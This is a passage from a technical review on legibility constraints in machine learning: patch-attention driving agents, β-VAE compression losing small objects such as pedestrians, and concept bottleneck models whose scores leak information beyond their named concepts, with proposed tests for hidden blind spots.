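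A softer form of attention avoids the cut-off but makes the display less complete. The CarRacing agent in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) has 1,024 output channels, each spreading its attention over 256 patches. The published animations mark only the patch with the largest weight in each channel, so an unmarked patch may still affect the agent.

### Distractions that the agent withstands

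The ten-patch agent averaged 914 points on CarRacing. Tang and colleagues then changed the game's appearance and tested the agent again without retraining it. They compared it with three agents that have no patch limit. The first is a world model, which starts by learning to compress each frame into a short code. The second has the same architecture, but all of it was trained directly on the driving score. The third was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and its network reads the full image.

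| Agent | Original game | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model trained on the score | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

The world model's score fell from 901 to 446 when the blob was added, but this is weak evidence for the bottleneck because PPO lost only 10 points. The world model learns to reconstruct whole images, so its code probably includes the blob even though it is irrelevant to driving.

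The results from the other two changes are better evidence for the bottleneck. With the black bars, the ten-patch agent lost 14 points while the others lost between 184 and 735. With the changed colours, it lost 48 and the others lost at least 246. But PPO has over 100 times as many learned numbers as the ten-patch agent, the world models have over 1,000 times as many, and the agents' training methods differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

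Results were similar in DoomTakeCover, a game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. A new floor texture barely changed the ten-patch agent's score (1,125 to 1,120), while the world model's fell from 959 to 218.

### Distractions that mislead it

The agent failed under other changes. When Tang and colleagues added a second lane parallel to the real one, the selected patches moved to the fake lane and the car crossed over to drive on it. When they replaced the grass with online videos, the agent selected a cat with a white belly instead of the road, and the car stopped.

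When the background was random noise, an agent trained on the normal game scored −58. Agents trained from scratch in the noise did better, but every patch they selected was on the noise, not the road. They scored 452 with 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20. The positions of the noisy patches probably let them drive by showing where the road wasn't, and more patches trace its outline better. The rising scores suggest that the limit on patches hurt performance here, although Tang and colleagues didn't train an unconstrained agent in the same noise.

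A viewer can see the white squares on a cat or a fake lane, so these failures aren't blind spots. That visibility is an advantage of the design. But the failures also suggest how the agent could miss a hazard. The number of patches is fixed, so each patch that goes to a cat leaves one fewer for the road.

### Hazards that the tests left out

Tang and colleagues chose main modifications that "should not cause changes of the core mission or critical information loss". They put the red blob north-east of the car so that it would cover little of the lane. In DoomTakeCover, they placed a box of text where it hid nothing the player needed. Ignoring the additions was therefore always the right response. No test put an obstacle on the road or a hazard outside the patches the agent usually selects. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suit attention-based methods, and that their agent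 might do as badly as others, or worse, if the important objects changed.

Such a hazard would be hard to detect from the average score. If one track in a hundred had an obstacle that reduced the car's score to zero, the average would fall by about 9 points, less than the standard deviation of 15 in the agent's scores on ordinary tracks.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) measured rare failures of this type of agent directly, by running the ten-patch agent and a world model on 2 million random tracks each. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899. But the ten-patch agent scored 150 or less on roughly 50 tracks (about 1 in 40,000), compared with 19 (1 in 105,000) for the world model, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

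However, this result doesn't show that the agent overlooked anything. The failures mostly occurred on tracks whose shape changed abruptly, and the tracks contained no obstacles. The world model is also a poor baseline because it too discards part of the image.

### One region instead of ten patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) tightened the bottleneck further. Its agent reduces the image to at most eight colours and groups adjoining pixels of the same colour into regions called proto-objects. It describes each region by 11 numbers for properties such as size, shape and colour, then selects one region and passes its centre to the controller. In a CarRacing frame, the agent chooses among about 13 regions instead of 529 patches.

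The agent uses only one point and mostly selects the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. It scored 910 on CarRacing, compared with 889 for a ten-patch agent that Pinto and Tavares trained with the same budget.

In DoomTakeCover, the reduction to eight colours erased the fireballs, the game's main hazard, so the attention step could never select them. The agent still scored 931, which was statistically indistinguishable from the ten-patch agent's 959. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which made it hard to hit because the monsters aim at the player's current position. This strategy would presumably fail against monsters that aimed ahead of the player, but Pinto and Tavares didn't test that. A version that selects ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, though it also had more elaborate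 image filters.

The comparison also weakens the claim that the ten-patch agent is readable. Its white squares mark fireballs, yet it scored no better than an agent that couldn't detect them. Pinto and Tavares suggest that its controller may also move periodically and ignore the fireballs' positions. If so, a viewer would see squares on the fireballs and wrongly conclude that the agent was dodging them. Madsen and colleagues' objection to probes, that a model may not use the information available to it, applies here too.

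### Patch selection in larger driving models

Engineers now make similar selections in much larger driving models, mainly to save computing time. These models convert image patches into vectors called tokens, and a pruning method discards many tokens before the model answers. The results are only indirect evidence about legibility, but the studies compare each pruned model with the same model using all its tokens.

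Average scores often barely change. In *ConDenseDrive* (2026), keeping 30% of the tokens lowered a driving score from 94.1 to 94.0, and keeping 70% raised it to 94.3. In *ST-Prune*, Sha, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when they measured abilities separately. They pruned DriveMM, a vision-language model for driving, to 25% of its tokens with several methods, including DivPrune, which selects tokens that differ from one another. With DivPrune, the average on OmniDrive, a test of scene description and reasoning, fell only from 64.4 to 62.5. On the NuInstruct test, the score for locating objects fell from 22.3 to 0, while the score for written descriptions rose from 24.7 to 33.2.

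In one NuInstruct scene, a vehicle approaches from behind and to the right, appearing small and near the edge of one of six camera views. The model answered that there was no risk, both with DivPrune and with a second method. DivPrune had kept tokens close to the vehicle, so a map of the selected patches would have suggested that the model had taken the vehicle into account.

This is close to a blind spot for a peripheral hazard, but Sha and colleagues compare only pruned models on this scene, so the full model might have missed the vehicle too. A score of 0 also suggests that the model lost the ability to locate objects in general, not just peripheral ones. The pruned model also had no retraining, whereas the ten-patch agent learned to drive under its constraint.

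A better selection rule can prevent much of the damage. Sha and colleagues' own method favours moving objects, recent frames and details that don't also appear in neighbouring cameras. With 25% of the tokens, it scored 24.3 for locating objects, slightly above the full model. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) found that randomly removing tokens to roughly halve the computation significantly reduced a model's ability to predict collisions. Merging tokens across space or time caused no significant loss, although given the margins of error, average precision could still have fallen by up to 0.05.

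Which objects are at risk depends on the selection rule, and they needn't be small. *Prune2Drive* (2025) describes a rule that keeps few tokens from areas with similar image features. In its failure examples, an orange bus and three white vehicles retain few tokens because they fill large parts of the image with uniform colour.

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, came closest to testing unexpected obstacles. They pruned 50% to 90% of a driving model's image tokens. The model's errors in predicting the car's path on recorded drives rose by only 2% to 6%. In a simulator that stages potential collisions, its safety score fell by 5% to 17%. In one example, the model still braked for a stationary car in its path after losing 75% of its tokens, but it braked less than when it kept all its tokens in a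 scrambled order.

The baseline is too weak to support a firm conclusion, since the full model already collided in 76.6% of the scenarios. Removing the whole image lowered the safety score by 14.6%, while one method of removing only half the tokens lowered it by 17.4%. The score also didn't fall steadily as pruning increased, so some of the differences may be noise.

### A test with a hazard outside the selected patches

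A direct test could add an obstacle to CarRacing that ends the run if the car hits it. The test would need a matched baseline, because an unconstrained agent may hit the obstacle too. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) shows how much models can omit without any legibility constraint. Shin gave language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly every case when asked for all significant findings. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it even when told to report only the nodule.

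The ten-patch agent discards most patches and also discards what the remaining ones show. Separating these effects takes three agents:

- the original, which passes on the positions of ten patches
- a version that passes on the positions and contents of ten patches
- a baseline that passes on the positions and contents of all 529 patches

A baseline with positions alone wouldn't work, because every frame contains the same 529 positions and only their order changes. All three agents should train on the same tracks, including a few with obstacles, and reach similar average scores on ordinary tracks. Researchers should also train each agent several times, since Pinto and Tavares found that evolution tends to lock in an early attention strategy.

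The selected patches in CarRacing lie mostly on the left side of the road, because the car drives anticlockwise around a closed circuit. To test for a blind spot, the researchers could place the same obstacle at the same distance on the left of the lane in some runs and on the right in others. A blind spot would cause extra collisions on the right that the baseline avoids. If the baseline hit 10% of those obstacles and the ten-patch agent hit 20%, about 200 tracks per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A later version could use the more realistic setting of *Fail2Drive* (2026), a modified driving simulator whose new obstacles include walls covered in photographs of road scenes.

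Shin counts an omission only if the same model reports the finding on the same case when asked openly. The driving test could likewise focus on tracks where the baseline avoids the obstacle. It should also count tracks where only the baseline crashes, because some disagreements will happen by chance.

The researchers should record whether the obstacle was among the ten selected patches before each crash. If it wasn't, an attentive viewer could have noticed that the obstacle had no white square. If it was, the controller may have treated its position as another piece of road edge, and the display would have marked the obstacle even though the car hit it. If the version that also passes on the patches' contents avoids these crashes, designers could fix the problem and still limit the agent to ten patches.

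## Disentanglement penalties and small objects

A disentanglement penalty encourages a model to store independent factors separately, but doesn't impose a hard limit like the ten-patch agent's. Even so, the best-known disentanglement penalty can remove a small object from a model's representation as completely as a hard limit would.

### The β-VAE objective

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each latent a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the decoder works from a random value under that curve. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and also pulls every curve towards a standard one, the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The β-VAE multiplies this pull by an adjustable number, β. In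 the notation of Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, the model maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z its latents, q(z|x) the encoder's curves and p(z) the prior. The first term is high when the reconstruction matches the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the curves are from the prior. For a single latent it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero only if μ is 0 and s is 1. A latent with those values for every image gives the decoder no information, so the KL term acts as a penalty on information. KL is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty.

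Burgess and colleagues explain why a heavier penalty tends to separate factors. It makes the encoder represent images as wide, overlapping distributions, so the decoder often confuses images with neighbouring codes. This does least harm when neighbouring codes belong to similar images, which favours latents that vary smoothly with the scene. Factors also differ in how much they affect the reconstruction, so the best code stores some more precisely than others. The encoder can set precision only separately for each latent, which encourages it to give each factor its own latent. Burgess and colleagues trained models on images of a blob whose horizontal and vertical position varied. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while a model with the penalty weight β set to 150 used two.

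### When a factor loses its latent

The downside of a larger β is easiest to calculate for a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best solution for a linear VAE matches that of probabilistic principal component analysis, a statistical method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. This lets us consider one direction at a time.

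Suppose the images vary along some direction with variance λ. The decoder multiplies the latent by a weight w and assumes that the true image differs from its output by noise with variance σ². With the best encoder for each w, the average loss is proportional to

λc / (w² + c) + c × ln((w² + c) / c), where c = βσ²

As w grows, the first part falls because the latent accounts for more of the variation, and the second part rises because the latent carries more information. The total is lowest at w² = λ − βσ². If λ is no larger than βσ², no positive w satisfies this equation and the best weight is zero. The model therefore keeps the direction only if

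λ > β × σ²

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same condition and notes that a small enough β always prevents the model from dropping a direction. For a direction the model keeps, the latent carries ½ ln(λ / βσ²) nats and the reconstruction's average squared error is βσ². For a dropped direction, the error is the full variance, λ.

A car's camera might record images with pixel values from 0 to 1. In 1% of the images, a distant pedestrian stands at one spot and changes 20 pixels by 0.5 each. If nothing else in the scene is correlated with the pedestrian, the variance along the direction of this change is 20 × 0.5² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.05. The lighting has a variance of 4, and the decoder's noise variance is 0.01.

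| | Variance | β = 1 (threshold 0.01) | β = 10 (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 4 | kept, error 0.01 | kept, error 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | kept, error 0.01 | lost, error 0.05 |
| Share of variance reproduced | | 99.5% | 96.3% |

The pedestrian disappears once β reaches 5. At β = 10 the reconstructions still reproduce 96.3% of the variance, but a driving system that receives only the latents can't detect whether a pedestrian is present.

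The model drops the pedestrian because the pedestrian is both small and rare. At β = 10, it would keep a 20-pixel pedestrian who appeared in half of the images (variance 1.25) or a rare one who filled 2,000 pixels (variance about 5). Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, as with a rare disease in a sparse risk score.

A threshold that is too low also causes problems. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) analyses data made of a signal plus noise and finds that, with the decoder's own noise variance fixed at 1, the most accurate model has β equal to the noise variance in the data. A smaller β makes the model reproduce noise. Choosing β well is harder when a pedestrian contributes less variance than the noise elsewhere in the image.

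Real encoders and decoders are not linear, so the exact threshold won't carry over, but Lucas and colleagues found that the linear analysis predicted the behaviour of deep VAEs reasonably well. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a weaker result that doesn't require linearity. If training reaches the best solution for each β, raising β never improves the reconstruction term.

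### The order in which factors enter

Burgess and colleagues observed the predicted order on dSprites, a set of images that each show a white figure on a black background. They gave a model the true position, size, shape and rotation of each figure, but limited how much of this information could reach the decoder, raising the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used only the position. Its reconstructions had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. A figure a few pixels out of place matches the original poorly, while one at the wrong angle still overlaps most of it.

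The model received the factors already separated, so it had nothing to disentangle. The order must come from the limited capacity combined with an error measured over pixels.

In response to this result, Burgess and colleagues replaced the constant penalty on information with a target for the KL term, which they raised gradually. Large factors get their own latents early, and smaller ones get theirs as the target rises. On coloured dSprites, the model separated all the factors, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals.

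In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) used this method for a simulated robot arm and two balls of different sizes. The arm could move one ball, while the other wandered at random. They report that such a model tends to encode the larger ball first and the smaller one only when capacity is sufficient. By the end of training, each ball usually had its own latents. The robot could then set goals for one ball at a time, and it explored as well as a robot that received the balls' true positions. With an ordinary VAE, whose latents mixed the two balls together, setting separate goals for each group of latents made exploration worse. Disentanglement helped here, but a model that stopped at a lower capacity might have had no latent for the smaller ball.

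The usual test of disentanglement can also fail to detect a missing factor. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) trained a β-VAE that encoded a figure's two position coordinates and its size but not its rotation. The model still scored 100% on the test, in which a classifier looks at the latents of images that share one factor and must identify that factor. The classifier recognised position and size from their latents and identified rotation by elimination. Kim and Mnih proposed a test without this flaw, but it requires knowing the true factors in advance.

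### The objects that DARLA lost

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *DARLA*, where an agent's reward depended on the objects that went missing. The agent trains a β-VAE on images, learns to act using only the latents, and then faces new conditions without retraining. In DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment, the agent had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. When β was high enough to separate the factors of the scene, these objects disappeared from the reconstructions.

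Higgins and colleagues kept β high and changed how they measured error. They trained a second network to repair corrupted images, and compared the original with the reconstruction by the features that this network computes, J:

‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction. With this error, the model captured the objects and still stored them separately from the room. In terms of the linear threshold, an object that covers few pixels can have low variance in the image but much higher variance in the features. The penalty therefore drops whatever has little effect on the chosen error. A hazard that barely affects the features in J could still be dropped.

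For the transfer tests, Higgins and colleagues compared DARLA with an otherwise identical agent whose vision model had a lower β and mixed the factors together. This is close to a matched baseline, and DARLA, the more constrained agent, generally did better. In DeepMind Lab, the agents had to collect cans and avoid hats in a pink room after learning to do so only in a green one. An agent that stores "can in a green room" as a single pattern may not recognise the can elsewhere. DARLA also did better when the task moved from a simulated robot arm to a real one, even though its vision model used only 8 of its 32 latents for the arm and the less constrained model used all 32.

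Discarding information helped the agent generalise because much of it was irrelevant to the task. But the vision model had already seen every type of object in both rooms, so the DeepMind Lab test covered new combinations of familiar things. It doesn't show how well DARLA would detect an object that was rare in its training images.

### Separation depends on an inductive bias

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model can't determine from images alone which factors to separate. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, set an object's size and brightness respectively, and both follow the standard bell curve. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model could use them as its latents and describe every image equally well, but changing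 one latent would alter both size and brightness.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are always infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the images. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, even unlimited data wouldn't help. A method can succeed only if it has an inductive bias towards the right factors, or if someone labels them.

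For the β-VAE, much of that bias comes from the reconstruction error. Burgess and colleagues suggest that its latents line up with factors such as position and size because those factors affect the error by different amounts. Lucas and colleagues' work on linear VAEs supports this, showing that the model can identify individual directions only if their variances differ, because directions with equal variances can be mixed freely. The differences that let the model separate its factors also determine which ones it drops first as β rises. A designer can't fix the problem just by making every factor affect the error equally, because the β-VAE would then be less likely to separate them.

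In practice the bias is also unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels, and classifiers didn't reliably learn from fewer examples when they used models with higher scores. The main reason to accept a legibility constraint is to make models easier for people to understand, and they did not test whether the methods did this.

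### What compression causes without the penalty

Kim and Mnih split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the amount of information that the latents carry about the image. The other part compares q(z), the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, with the prior, in which all latents are independent. Only this second part encourages disentanglement, but β multiplies both. For a linear VAE and normally distributed data, q(z) matches the prior at the best solution, so the second part is zero whatever the value of β. The penalty then falls entirely on information, so if the model loses a direction, compression is the cause.

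The threshold suggests the same conclusion, because it depends only on the product of β and σ². An ordinary VAE that assumes a noise variance of 0.1 loses the same pedestrian at β = 1. Lucas and colleagues show that β and the noise variance are interchangeable in deep VAEs too, since for any β there is a noise variance and a learning rate that produce identical training steps. They also show that the KL term isn't solely responsible, since fitting the linear model by exact likelihood, without a KL term, can drop the same directions if the noise variance is fixed too high. They recommend learning this variance from the data.

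Penalizing only the dependence between latents avoids the extra compression. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from being independent. In the linear case with normally distributed data, this penalty is zero at the ordinary VAE's best solution, so the FactorVAE keeps the pedestrian however large γ is. On images of two-dimensional shapes, the best FactorVAE scored about 0.82 for disentanglement, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. It still struggled to separate shape and rotation. Independence alone also isn't enough, because latents that carry no information are independent too.

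These comparisons use reconstruction error averaged over whole images, which could hide the loss of a small object. One could test this directly by training an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE on the same street scenes, then training a classifier on each model's latents to detect distant pedestrians. If only the β-VAE's classifier missed them, the extra compression would be the cause. If the FactorVAE's classifier missed them too, but the classifier for an ordinary VAE with similar reconstruction error detected them, the independence penalty itself would have created a blind spot.

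Small objects also disappear from models with no disentanglement penalty, a problem Okada and Taniguchi (2020) call "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. They studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model by autoencoding and trains on the model's predictions. Small or thin objects that mattered for the task were missing or misplaced in the reconstructions, because errors on them were tiny compared with errors on the rest of the image.

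### Replacing pixel error

Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder. Their model, Dreaming, learns to pick out each image's latents from those of many other images, so it benefits from encoding a small object that helps tell images apart. It achieved the best scores on five simulated robot tasks in which Dreamer loses objects. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) also has no decoder and trains its features to avoid redundancy. It did substantially better than the alternatives on five tasks from DMC-Subtle, a benchmark that penalises models for discarding small but critical objects. Avoiding redundancy resembles a penalty on dependence, so this is some evidence that a model can separate its features without losing small objects. However, the objects in these tasks are essential to success, unlike most peripheral hazards.

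A model can lose objects that don't matter for the task even when it isn't trained to minimize pixel error. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a robot's world model that learns without reconstructing images. After training, the researchers froze the model and taught a separate decoder to draw its predictions. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, the drawings showed the block but almost none of the distracting objects. The decoder might have failed to draw them, but simple probes of the latents also suggested that the model kept little information about them. Leaving them out is useful for a robot that only has to push the block.

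Other designs deliberately favour what the task requires. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, note that a VAE-style world model devotes capacity to the background when the important objects fill little of the image. Their model dims parts of the image before encoding it and reconstructs only what remains. A penalty keeps the visible area small, and a second objective trains the features to encode the action the agent has just taken. The model matches DreamerV3, a 2023 version of Dreamer, on standard control tasks and outperforms it when the background is distracting.

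This design could make peripheral hazards harder to detect. Islam and Huber explain that predicting the agent's action preserves what the agent can control and ignores variation that it can't. The agent can't control a pedestrian who walks into the road, so the model may ignore the pedestrian unless collisions occur often enough in training for the rewards to compensate. The model also decides where to look from its memory of earlier frames, before it processes the current one. If someone appears in a dimmed area, the new frame can't redirect attention until the next step, and then only if enough of the person shows through the dimming. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model detects such hazards, because all of its distractions are things the agent should ignore.

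*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead measures which pixels affect a finished controller by covering parts of the image and recording how the controller's actions change. The world model then gives those pixels more weight and reproduces everything else less accurately. This protects small objects that the controller already responds to, but if the controller doesn't respond to distant pedestrians, covering them doesn't change its actions and they get no extra weight.

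A model can also avoid the dependence on size by giving each object its own set of numbers. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a few labelled frames to decide which objects in a video game to track. When the model had no image to use as well, performance fell sharply if the researchers removed the object that the player controls from the list of tracked objects. A tiny object on such a list can count as much as a large one, but the list leaves out any hazard that nobody labelled, even a large one.

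## Concept layers: what they omit and what leaks through

A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions on a list of named concepts, so it depends on people having listed the right ones. In principle it can't respond to anything else, but most of these models also pass on information that the names don't describe. This often restores the accuracy lost to an incomplete list and may even let a model react to an unlisted danger, but the named concepts then no longer explain the decision.

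### How the model decides and how people correct it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for turning an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and they train each unit to predict its concept. The finished model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g predicts the concepts, and f turns those predictions into a decision, ŷ. One of their models read 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, from knee X-rays and used them to grade arthritis. Another read 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from photographs of birds and used them to choose among 200 species. They trained the two parts in three ways:

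- independently, so that f learns to decide from the true concepts
- in sequence, so that f learns from the predictions of a finished g
- jointly, so that both minimise the decision loss plus λ times the concept loss

Joint training can change the concept scores to improve the decision, and a smaller λ allows larger changes.

On the X-rays, the concept layer didn't reduce accuracy. The typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time. The joint model, which could adjust its scores, was wrong 19.9% of the time, and the other two were wrong about 24% of the time.

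A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score, and f then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true values. Correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the scores no longer matched the concepts well.

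The layer can also protect a model from misleading patterns. The team pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error was 62.7%, while the concept models' errors were between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the concept model relies less on any one background.

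When the list is complete, a concept layer can also reduce the error that comes from limited data. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear case in which the target depends only on the concepts and noise. With k concepts, d input variables, and noise variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the target, they found that for large samples

excess error with concepts / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

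Excess error is the error above the lowest possible error. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, σ_Y² = 4 and σ_C² = 1, the ratio is at most 0.28. The result doesn't apply if the input contains anything else that matters for the target.

### A danger that is not on the list

Suppose the building-site monitor examines 1,000 scenes using an incomplete checklist. A fault on the checklist is present in 100 scenes. Another 20 have no listed fault but show a bulging trench wall, which the checklist doesn't include. The other 880 are safe. The monitor fills in every checklist correctly and decides from the yes-or-no answers alone.

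The 20 trench scenes and the 880 safe ones all produce the same checklist, with every fault marked absent, so the monitor has to treat all 900 alike. If it raises no alarms, it misses all 20 trenches but is still correct on about 98% of the scenes. If it raises an alarm for every scene, it catches all 20 but also raises 880 false alarms. Its best risk estimate for each scene is 20/900, or about 2.2%. More training data wouldn't help, and an inspector who audited the checklists would find no mistakes.

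But most concept models pass the decision network scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the score for "missing guardrail" is 0.01 in safe scenes and 0.10 in trench scenes, perhaps because churned-up ground often appears near missing guardrails in the training data. The decision network can then catch all 120 hazards by raising an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.05. The guardrail score still rounds to the correct yes-or-no answer in every scene, so concept accuracy remains perfect.

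The explanation is now wrong, because it attributes the alarm to a guardrail that is in place. An inspector who checks the guardrail and sets its score to 0 also turns off the alarm for the trench.

### Defining and measuring leakage

The guardrail score leaks. To make this precise, researchers use mutual information, I(A; B), the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Write C_i for the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i for the model's score and Y for the correct decision. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage:

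- task leakage, where I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
- inter-concept leakage, where I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for some other concept j

In both cases, the score carries more information about something else than the true concept does. A list of concepts is incomplete if the input still carries information about the decision once the true concepts are known (I(Y; X | C) > 0).

In the example, the uncertainty about whether a scene is hazardous is 0.53 bits. The true checklist removes 0.39 bits, and the remaining 0.14 bits per scene measure how incomplete the list is. The leaky scores remove all 0.53 bits.

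*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests a related measure on artificial data, where the researchers can set how much of the input information beyond the concepts affects the target.

A direct comparison of the two quantities can miss some leakage. If a score loses 0.1 bits about its own concept and gains 0.1 bits about something else, the totals are equal. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by holding the true concepts fixed. For an unlisted factor N and the layer's scores Z, they estimate

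[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

H is uncertainty, so the ratio is the share of the uncertainty about N that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. It is estimated by training two small networks to predict N, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores, then comparing their losses. For the trench walls, the ratio would be about 98%. The method needs labels for the unlisted factor, so it can't detect leakage about a hazard nobody has thought of.

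### Accuracy after the leak is closed

Almudévar and colleagues withheld factors from the concept lists of five image datasets. They compared an unconstrained network, an ordinary concept bottleneck model and their own stricter version, which adds a penalty to make each concept's score predictable from that concept's label. This discourages the score from encoding other information. The table gives the average leakage ratio for withheld factors that matter to the task, and the task accuracy, both in per cent.

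| Dataset | Leakage, unconstrained | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
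| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The usual scores were misleading on the first two datasets. The ordinary model identified nearly every object and predicted every listed concept correctly, but most of its accuracy depended on information outside the list. When the penalty removed that information, accuracy fell to between 25% and 30%. A simpler method, which rounds the concept predictions before the decision, gave almost the same result.

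The evidence from the photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strictest version removed little of the leakage, so its small loss of accuracy doesn't show that a truly strict layer would lose little accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the leakage remains difficult for varied images.

The withheld factors also appear more often than a peripheral hazard would. Floor colour, for example, is present in every Shapes3D image, so training strongly rewards a model for encoding it in the concept scores. A danger in 2% of scenes affects the average loss much less, so the model may never learn to encode it. A closer test would withhold a rare hazard from the concept list and compare how often an unconstrained, an ordinary and a strict model detect it.

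### Correct decisions from wrong concepts

Rounding the scores doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation either, because a model can mark the wrong concepts as present and use them as a code for the right answer. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) measured this on images of birds and of scenes such as offices and streets. It compared concept scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to scores from a predictor trained on human labels. Both kinds of model then selected a few active concepts for each image.

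The most accurate bird model used CLIP's scores and classified 83.2% of the photographs correctly, but only 15.3% of the concepts it marked as active were present in the bird. A model with the trained predictor classified 77.5% correctly, and 53.8% of its active concepts were present. Someone comparing only accuracy would choose the first model, whose explanations are mostly false.

The usual measure of concept accuracy hides the problem because it counts every correct yes or no. Another CLIP model scored 88.2% on it with a precision of only 17.5%, while the model with 53.8% precision scored 90.2%. The bird data have 312 attributes, and the two birds that Panousis and Marcos show in detail have 28 and 30 of them. A model that marked every attribute absent would score at least 90% on either bird.

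A proposed measure, also called Clarity, combines accuracy, concept precision and the share of inactive concepts in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. In one study, 50 people judged from the displayed concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Their average trust in a model correlated with Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94. The p-values imply that only eight models were compared, so the difference between the two correlations means little.

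Neither measure would reveal a missed danger, because precision covers only the concepts that a model marks as active. A model can miss a rare hazard every time without lowering its precision.

### The argument for allowing leakage
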